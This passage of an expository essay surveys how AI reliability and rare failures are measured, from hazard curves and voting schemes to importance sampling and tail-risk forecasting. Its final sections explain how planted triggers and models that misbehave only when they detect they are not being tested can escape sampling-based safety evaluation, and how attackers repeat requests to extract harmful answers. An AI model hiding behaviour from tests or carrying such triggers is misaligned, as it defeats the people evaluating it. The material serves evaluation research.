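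People attempting METR's tasks did better on long ones than a constant risk of failure per hour would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply a 0.4% success rate on twelve-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) They may have been better at correcting mistakes, though combining people of different ability would also produce this pattern.

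Ord withdrew the hypothesis of constant risk in February 2026, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with curves of the form e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*). Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *s* sets the scale, and *k* is 1 if the risk per minute is constant. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that *k* was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, which suggests that the risk falls as a task proceeds.

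The choice of curve matters most when a task requires high reliability. An agent's 99% horizon is about a seventieth of its 50% horizon if the risk is constant, but less than a thousandth if *k* is 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than the *k* = 0.6 curve and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long, so Ord considers such horizons deeply uncertain.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such curves can't show that the risk falls within a task. Suppose the risk is constant within each task, but half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the rest have a half-life of ten. The agent completes 72% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally risky, that rate would imply that it completes 4% of ten-hour tasks. It completes 25%, because it still succeeds at half of the tasks with the ten-hour half-life. The risk therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, even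 though it is constant within each one.

If the risk within each task is constant, four runs of the same task should all succeed as often as one run of a task four times as long. The horizon for four successes should then be four times shorter than the ordinary one, but Zhao cites an analysis in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. So an agent that succeeds at a task once is more likely to succeed at it again than a constant risk implies.

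Zhao's own tests support the same conclusion for five leading models in METR's older data, but the results for the newer data depend on how METR obtained the human times. One explanation is that the risk rises during a task. Another is that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for an AI agent, so some two-hour tasks are easy for it and others are almost impossible.

Good evidence supports the second explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI agents as the time a person needs rises from 2 to 30 minutes, though they do outside that range. Many failures on long tasks therefore come from something in the particular task that the agent can't do, not from accumulated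 random slips. Testing that part of the task alone might expose the problem.

Time horizons have grown quickly, but current ones are hard to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that systematic errors in the human task times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would hardly affect the rate of growth.

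METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Time horizons on everyday work also seem to be much shorter than the benchmark suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's results with internal figures from two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

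### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning that gets roughly one step in a thousand wrong. The model would have practically no chance of making every move correctly in a single attempt.

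Their system makes a separate request to the model for each move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The prompt omits the rest of the history, so earlier reasoning can't interfere with the current step. The error rate per step stayed about the same as the researchers added disks.

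The system also asks for each move several times, until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose the right answer has probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative. Every sequence of votes that the right answer wins has a mirror image that the wrong answer wins. The winner always has exactly *k* more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins with probability

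1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If each vote is wrong one time in a thousand and the required lead *k* is 3, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion steps, so a million-step task has a 99.9% chance of success. *k* grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need just a few more votes per step.

This calculation assumes that errors on the same step are independent, and voting doesn't help if the model keeps making the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. In the full task, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than we would expect if errors were independent, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

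Many of these repeated errors came from answers that were very long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. The system discarded any answer that was over 750 tokens or had a formatting error and asked again. This removed some of the errors, and the system completed the whole task without a mistake.

### Checking the steps instead of the task

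Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rate from a random sample of single steps. The sample was informative because the prompt for each step contained everything that could affect the answer. To test move 700,000, for example, a tester can work out the position of the disks and start there, without running the 699,999 moves before it.

If such a system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, checking every possible step once is enough, because a run of any length is correct when each step leads from a correct position to the next correct one. Twenty disks have about 3.5 billion possible positions, but the strategy in the prompt passes through only about a million of them. If the answers vary, the chance of failure over the whole task is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps, even if the errors aren't independent.

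Sampling the steps gives a weaker guarantee. A single step that the model nearly always gets wrong would ruin almost every attempt, and voting would select the wrong answer. A random sample of 10,000 steps has less than a 1% chance of including that step.

None of this works if a step depends on context that the test leaves out. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, a model could process a word and a running total correctly in a fresh conversation but get the same inputs wrong after a history full of mistakes. Clearing the history and passing on only a short record of the current state avoids this problem if the record is complete.

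For the Tower of Hanoi, the positions of the disks and the previous move are a complete record. METR excludes long tasks that are easily split into independent pieces, and counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. If the record omits a failed repair, an agent can respond sensibly to every record and still keep trying that repair.

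## Failures of deployed models on short inputs and in long conversations

Widely used models get some one-sentence questions wrong, and some conversations with them start well but go wrong much later.

### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

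The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. To pass a group, a model had to answer every variant correctly on each of four runs, and the five models passed only 85.8% of groups on average. A model with 97% accuracy that made its mistakes independently would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The five models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated in certain groups.

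Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of the wrong answers involved misjudged positions, directions or paths, and 23% involved miscounted objects. Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

Models did far worse than people on the visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which include counting tangled loops and separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%. Short trick questions in text are no longer so hard for models. On SimpleBench, a set of over 200 such questions, nine people averaged 83.7% and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The SimpleBench site has since crossed out its claim that people beat every tested model.

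These inputs are short by human standards, but there are far too many possible inputs of the same length to check them all, so people had to find the failures by thinking of likely weaknesses.

### Choosing the questions

Kelly and colleagues started with social-media posts about elementary mistakes by new models. They built 500 trial questions from these posts, public lists of failures and elementary exams, and used the questions to define 23 basic skills. They then wrote new questions for each skill.

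A new question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be simple to explain and easy for people without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to be surprising.

None of the 18 models tested passed every group, so every one of them fails on some short inputs. The scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers had discarded questions that all five models always got right. The scores also don't show what share of a model's failures occur on short inputs, because the exam contains no long conversations.

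### Instructions spread over several turns

Laban and Hayashi tested models on instructions split across several turns. In one example, the user wants to know how long a boy needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for a snowball fight, then supplies the details one at a time. Models often guessed the missing facts, answered too early and kept relying on that answer after the user gave the real facts. Splitting the instructions lowered scores by an average of 39% across combinations of model and task, compared with giving the complete instruction.

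Splitting an instruction also changes its wording. To measure the effect of the rewording alone, Laban and Hayashi put all the pieces into a single message as a list. The models kept 95.1% of their original score on average, and three of the smaller ones kept 86% to 92%. Rewording a short problem therefore did little harm on average, though some individual answers may still have changed from right to wrong.

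*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that rewording mattered more for some systems that search documents before answering. Their performance fell as soon as a question was reworded as a set of clues. Other systems found the right documents but failed to use them over several turns.

In another of Laban and Hayashi's tests, the user ended the conversation by repeating every piece in one message. GPT-4o scored 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when it received all the pieces in one message with no earlier conversation. Testing the final message alone would have missed many of these failures.

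However, two turns are enough to cause the drop. When the researchers split each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, using more than two made little difference to the reliability of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), extra training recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance on mathematics problems.

### The first follow-up question

In newer tests on other tasks, most of the drop in scores also comes early. *ToolTurns* (2026) covers agents that use tools to handle a series of related requests, and *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' medical questions. The table gives average scores out of 100.

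| Test | Model | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ToolTurns* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| *ThReadMed-QA* | Claude Haiku | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 |
| *ThReadMed-QA* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 |

GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 at the first follow-up in the medical test. These comparisons are less controlled than Laban and Hayashi's, because a follow-up is a different question and may be harder. In *ToolTurns*, the model that judged the answers also had no access to evidence that an agent had gathered for earlier requests, which may have affected the follow-up scores.

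Programming conversations follow a similar pattern. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight turns in which the user kept changing the requirements. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the tasks lost previously correct behaviour. For five of the six models, the largest losses came at turn two or three, so a three-turn test would have caught many of them. Later turns rarely repaired the lost behaviour.

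### Failures that take a long session

Some failures barely show in the first few minutes of a conversation. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) studied models that can listen and speak at the same time, in sessions of about ten minutes. The average quality score of one model, Raon-SpeechChat, fell from 4.62 in the first minute to 1.03 in the last, and the decline became prominent only in the final two or three minutes. Another model, Moshi, went from failing to respond in time in 12.7% of cases in the eighth minute to 70.2% in the ninth. Any number of one-minute tests would have missed both collapses.

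In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged a more gradual problem in ChatGPT, whose safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. OpenAI did not report how often this happens or how long a conversation is when the problem begins.

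OpenAI later said an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. It reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that further changes had improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, these improvements don't show how often the safeguards still fail.

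Some of these failures may depend more on context than on length. OpenAI describes requests that seem ordinary on their own but become dangerous in light of something the user said earlier. Two messages could be enough to expose such a failure, but the test would have to include the earlier one, because answering the last message alone would be harmless. If the earlier message came in a separate conversation, testing single conversations of any length would miss the failure.

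*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that the share of safe responses fell as users kept pursuing a harmful aim. The study was not designed to show whether conversation length alone caused the decline.

There is some evidence that the latest message matters more than the history. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the internal activity of three open-weight models had moved from the pattern it usually shows when they act as helpful assistants. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to this pattern when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

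The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the model's previous answer. So some failures late in a conversation might also occur in a short one that ends with the same message. The evidence is indirect, because what a user writes also depends on the conversation so far. A direct test would delete earlier messages, as in delta debugging, and check whether the model still gave the harmful answer.

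### Long work made of separate requests

A long task can consist of many shorter inputs. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by asking them to edit documents such as accounts and recipes, then to reverse each edit. Each request was a fresh session containing only the current files, typically about 15,000 tokens in total. A perfect model would restore the original every time. After 20 requests, even the three leading models in the study had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

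Infrequent, large mistakes, each of which lowered the score by at least ten points in a single edit and reversal, caused about 80% of the damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro made such a mistake in 6.5% of runs during the first edit and reversal, and in 38.1% by the end of the tenth. If the risk had stayed constant, the second figure would have been 49%, so there is no sign that the risk rose as the work went on. Some documents were probably much harder than others, which would make early mistakes more common. Repeating the first edit and reversal on many documents should therefore expose many of these mistakes, whereas repeated one-minute tests would not expose the speech models' collapse.

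Laban and colleagues warn that scores after two requests don't always predict scores after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two requests, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but fell to 48.3% and 64.1% after 20. Still, the two rankings were fairly similar, and none of the 19 models moved by more than three places.

### Short failures are easier to find

The failures in Kelly and colleagues' exam fit one version of the small-scope hypothesis, that most faulty systems fail on some small case, but they are not evidence that most *kinds* of failure appear in some small case. A speech model could get a word wrong in the first minute of a conversation and also collapse in the ninth, and fixing the first fault would not necessarily prevent the second.

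To interpret a perfect score on a set of short tests, a developer would need to know how often models with such scores still fail in long conversations. The exam's results can't be used to estimate this rate because none of its 18 models passed every group.

Counting reported failures wouldn't show whether models fail more often on short inputs or in long conversations, because short failures are much easier to report. Anyone can paste a one-line question into a chatbot and post a screenshot of the answer, and others can try the same question. A failure after 200 messages may depend on all of them, and the user may not want to publish a private conversation. Studies of software failures have a similar gap in reporting.

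Kelly and colleagues' exam has some of this bias, because its categories began with mistakes people had shared online. The requirement that failures be simple and surprising strengthens the bias. According to Rojas, Google is now running a public contest for more everyday questions that models get wrong, with $50,000 of merchandise as prizes.

Failures in long conversations can still become public despite this bias when they cause serious harm. OpenAI published its 2025 statement after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. Less harmful failures in long conversations are more likely to go unreported.

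Simulated conversations let researchers look for failures without waiting for reports. Laban and Hayashi ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations, including the single-message versions, for about $5,000. But their simulated users stayed on the subject and always supplied enough information by the end. Real users often do neither, so Laban and Hayashi think their results probably underestimate how much performance drops in practice.

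## Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

Developers can estimate how often a language model fails by testing a random sample of the conversations users might have with it, since nobody can check them all. The sample can include inputs of any length, so the method isn't limited to small cases. It works less well for rare failures, because a widely used model can fail thousands of times a day at a rate too low to show up in testing.

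### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose a model fails on a random query with probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *p* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If there are no failures in *n* independent trials, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. This is called the rule of three, and it holds because if the rate were higher than 3/*n*, fewer than one in twenty samples of *n* trials would have no failures.

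After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that answers a billion queries a day would fail 300,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure.

The tests also have to be independent. If a test set contains 100 questions with 100 close variants of each, and the variants of a question always pass or fail together, the 10,000 tests count as only 100, so the bound is 3%, not 0.03%. Something similar happened in *Humanity's First Exam*, where the best models' mistakes were concentrated in certain groups of variants.

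The bound also depends on how reliably the person or program judging the answers detects failures. If the judge misses half of all failures, a sample with no detected failures limits only the rate of failures the judge can detect, and the bound on the true rate doubles.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare event's probability by sampling from a distribution in which the event is common, then reweighting the results. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in ordinary use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the distribution used for testing. *F*(*x*) is 1 if the model fails on *x* and 0 otherwise. After *n* tests, the estimated failure rate is

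(1/*n*) × the sum of *F*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the tested inputs.

An input that is a thousand times as common in testing as in ordinary use therefore counts for a thousandth as much.

For example, suppose a model fails only when a query contains two particular rare words. Each word appears in one query in 1,000, independently of the other, so the failure rate is one in a million. A tester generates 1,000 queries in which each word appears half the time, so about 250 will contain both words and fail. Each failure has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 in a million, so the estimate is 250 × 0.000004/1,000, which is one in a million.

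The standard error of this estimate is about 5%. Direct sampling would need roughly 333 million queries to be as precise, and 1,000 ordinary queries would almost certainly include no failures.

The method can badly underestimate the failure rate if the test distribution leaves out a kind of failure. Suppose the model also fails on a third word, which appears in one ordinary query in 10,000 but never in the tester's queries. The true failure rate is then about 101 in a million, but the estimate stays at one in a million however many queries the tester runs. Repeated runs give similar estimates, so the tester can't detect the error from the results.

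Test queries that include the third word only very rarely meet the mathematical requirement but do not solve the problem. If one test query in a billion contains the word, nearly every run of 1,000 tests will miss it. About one run in a million will include it, and that single failure, with a weight of 100,000, will push the estimated probability to about 100, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. The estimate is right on average over all possible runs, but no single run gives a useful estimate.

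### Rare outputs of small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on transformers with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random tokens from sources such as Python code or Spanish text. The rare event was the model giving one particular token the highest score, which had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs per source, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

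The importance sampling methods favoured input tokens that raised the target token's score. Another method extrapolated from the model's internal activity. It split each recorded state into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 recorded states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumed that the two parts were independent. Importance sampling gave better estimates overall.

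Importance sampling still has to find some inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton point out that this can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. The hash function SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit number that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen number, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of the probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

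Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs and found that importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. The method that combines parts of internal states avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

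Parulekar and Liu's method reaches a rare event through a series of easier stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, each reached by one in ten of the cases that reached the stage before. The method searches among internal states instead of inputs, and its estimates were less biased but more scattered than the older method's. The older method tends to overestimate, so it scored better when underestimating a risk was treated as much worse than overestimating it.

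Some of the internal states that the new method finds may not correspond to any real input. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits on harmful behaviour. The "true" probabilities they used for comparison were also uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

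*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that avoids sampling. According to Parulekar and Liu, it can outperform direct sampling even for rare events, but it applies to simple networks with random weights, not to trained transformers.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures among far more queries than they had tested. A query can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if the model refuses it almost every time. They measured this chance for each query in a small sample, then used the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set.

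The prediction relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the theory implies that −ln(*p*) for the riskiest of *n* queries shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. The following invented figures illustrate such a forecast, with −ln(*p*) halving at each step.

| Number of queries | −ln(*p*) for the riskiest | Chance of a harmful answer to it |
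|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

A developer who tested 1,000 of these queries once each would probably see no harmful answers. But the trend implies that among 100,000 such queries, at least one would give a harmful answer about one time in seven.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

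The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten, did worse, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model to calculate. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues instead sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword, and their forecasts of the highest risk were off by 17 percentage points on average.

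They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of up to 500,000 queries once. This chance can be high even when the risk for each query is low. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, at least one harmful answer is almost certain.

The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the sample. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the trend by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect this to work, but checking it directly would take too many queries to be practical. The trend also reflects only the kinds of query in the sample. If a completely different kind causes failures, the ten riskiest queries in the sample may not reveal it.

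### Asking the same question 10,000 times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give harmful answers when the same request is repeated. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safeguards. Each model answered every request once by always choosing the most probable token, then 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful.

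| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. But Olmo's result suggests that the judge made such errors less often, at least on Olmo's answers. Even if all of Olmo's flagged requests were false alarms, and the errors were spread evenly across requests, the judge would have wrongly flagged only about one answer in 50,000.

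To avoid generating 10,000 answers per request, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled from an altered version of each model that gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from brute force but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

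Another model then reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, with no attempt to make them more effective. Some rewordings changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request, rewording raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording therefore gives little assurance about another, even if both are equally short.

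Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. This was a fairly easy test, because the random split put versions of nearly every request in both groups and the second group was only about twice as large as the first.

### Rewriting stories and splitting answers

Physicists and chemists have long used special sampling methods to study events that ordinary simulations almost never produce. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies one of these methods to a model with 8 million weights that writes children's stories. The aim was to find out how often the model would write something very hard to read, according to a formula based on word and sentence length.

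The method cuts a finished story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours harder text. After many rounds with different strengths of this preference, a calculation removes the bias and recovers the original probabilities. The method reached stories orders of magnitude rarer than any detectable in about four million ordinary samples. Doubling the number of rounds changed some of the lowest estimates substantially, so those are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

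Many of the rare stories repeated the same syllable dozens of times, as in a character called "Trurururu", and the model had given this nonsense a high probability. Someone looking only for long words and complicated sentences might not have expected this kind of failure.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), avoids biased sampling. The original model writes many answers at once, and the method pauses at intervals to group similar partial answers. It copies answers in small but promising groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

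Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 1/100, and one looks likely to become harmful. The method could replace it with 50 copies, each with a weight of 1/5,000, then keep a random 50 of the other 99 and raise their weights to 0.0198 each. If five of the copies and none of the other answers end up harmful, the estimated probability is 5/5,000, or 0.1%.

Liu and colleagues proved that this estimate is correct on average no matter how the method groups the answers. But individual runs are unreliable when the groups are poor. In one test, where the true probability was about one in 80,000, random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs.

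With better groups, the average of 40 runs was within 1% of the true value, compared with 35% for Angell and colleagues' method. But results from single runs varied by more than the probability being estimated, so the error in either average could easily be due to chance. By the researchers' own measure, this version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

In another test, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to a request about illegal goods 0.25% of the time. An older method that steers the model towards harmful answers estimated this rate as zero in all five runs of 1,024 samples. Direct sampling with the same number of samples would have found at least one harmful answer about 92% of the time. An estimate of zero from a more complex method is therefore not necessarily better evidence of safety than direct sampling that finds no harmful answers.

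Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when someone broadens the definition of a failure after collecting the samples. Methods that had aimed their sampling at the original failures had rarely produced the milder ones that the broadest definition added, so they estimated less than half the true rate under that definition. The best weighted-ensemble estimates were within about 2% of the true rate, because their samples came from the original model. Underestimating the rate in this way is the mistake in the example with the third word, and a developer could easily make it if they learned of a new kind of harm after testing.

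### What an estimate depends on

A bounded exhaustive check doesn't depend on which inputs are common, but without a cutoff theorem or some version of the small-scope hypothesis, it gives no assurance about inputs beyond its bound. An estimate of the failure rate covers prompts of every length, weighted by how often they appear in the test distribution. This difference may matter little for ordinary programs, since random samples of slightly larger data structures detected about as many seeded faults as complete sets of smaller ones. For language models, sampling lets testers include long conversations that no exhaustive check could reach, but the estimate holds only while people use the model as the tester assumed.

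Suppose 1% of queries come in long conversations, where the model fails once in 1,000 queries, and it fails once in a million on the rest. The overall failure rate is about 11 in a million. If that share grows to 10%, the overall rate rises to about 101 in a million, although the model hasn't changed. An earlier estimate of the overall rate would then be out of date, but a developer who had estimated the two rates separately could use them to recalculate it.

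Jones and colleagues suggest collecting test queries from past usage or a small trial release. This makes the test distribution more realistic, but users may change what they ask once they learn what a model can do. Angell and colleagues did not test conversations with several turns, which would also require a model of how users respond.

### Adversaries and rare triggers

An attacker chooses queries deliberately rather than at random. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, repeating it about 30,000 times gives a 95% chance of getting at least one, by the same calculation as the rule of three. The attacker can also look for a wording that is more likely to succeed and then use it every time. Jones and colleagues' forecasts don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

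The two kinds of assurance differ most when a fault has a specific trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the whole prompt is one particular pair of tokens, and one ordinary query in a billion is that pair. A random test of 10,000 queries will almost certainly miss the fault. An estimate of one failure in a billion would be correct, but anyone who knows the pair could cause the failure at will. Checking all 2.5 billion two-token prompts would find the fault, provided the tester can recognise the misbehaviour.

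With a trigger of five tokens, the exhaustive check is no longer possible. If all token sequences were equally likely, a five-token prompt would have about a 3 in 10²⁴ chance of matching the trigger. At a billion such prompts a day, a match would occur about once in 860 billion years. Importance sampling helps only if the tester can find prompts that set off the fault, and someone who plants a fault may be able to hide it from every efficient test.

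Wu and Hilton discuss the related problem of a model that looks for signs that it is being tested and misbehaves only when it finds none. An estimate from ordinary tests would then describe only how the model behaves in tests. They suggest using a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some probability, then estimating whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. Catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that the model could never cause one by accident.

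But a broader distribution gives less probability to any particular input. A uniform distribution over five-token prompts gives each prompt a probability about 300 trillion times smaller than that of the rarest events in Wu and Hilton's experiments.
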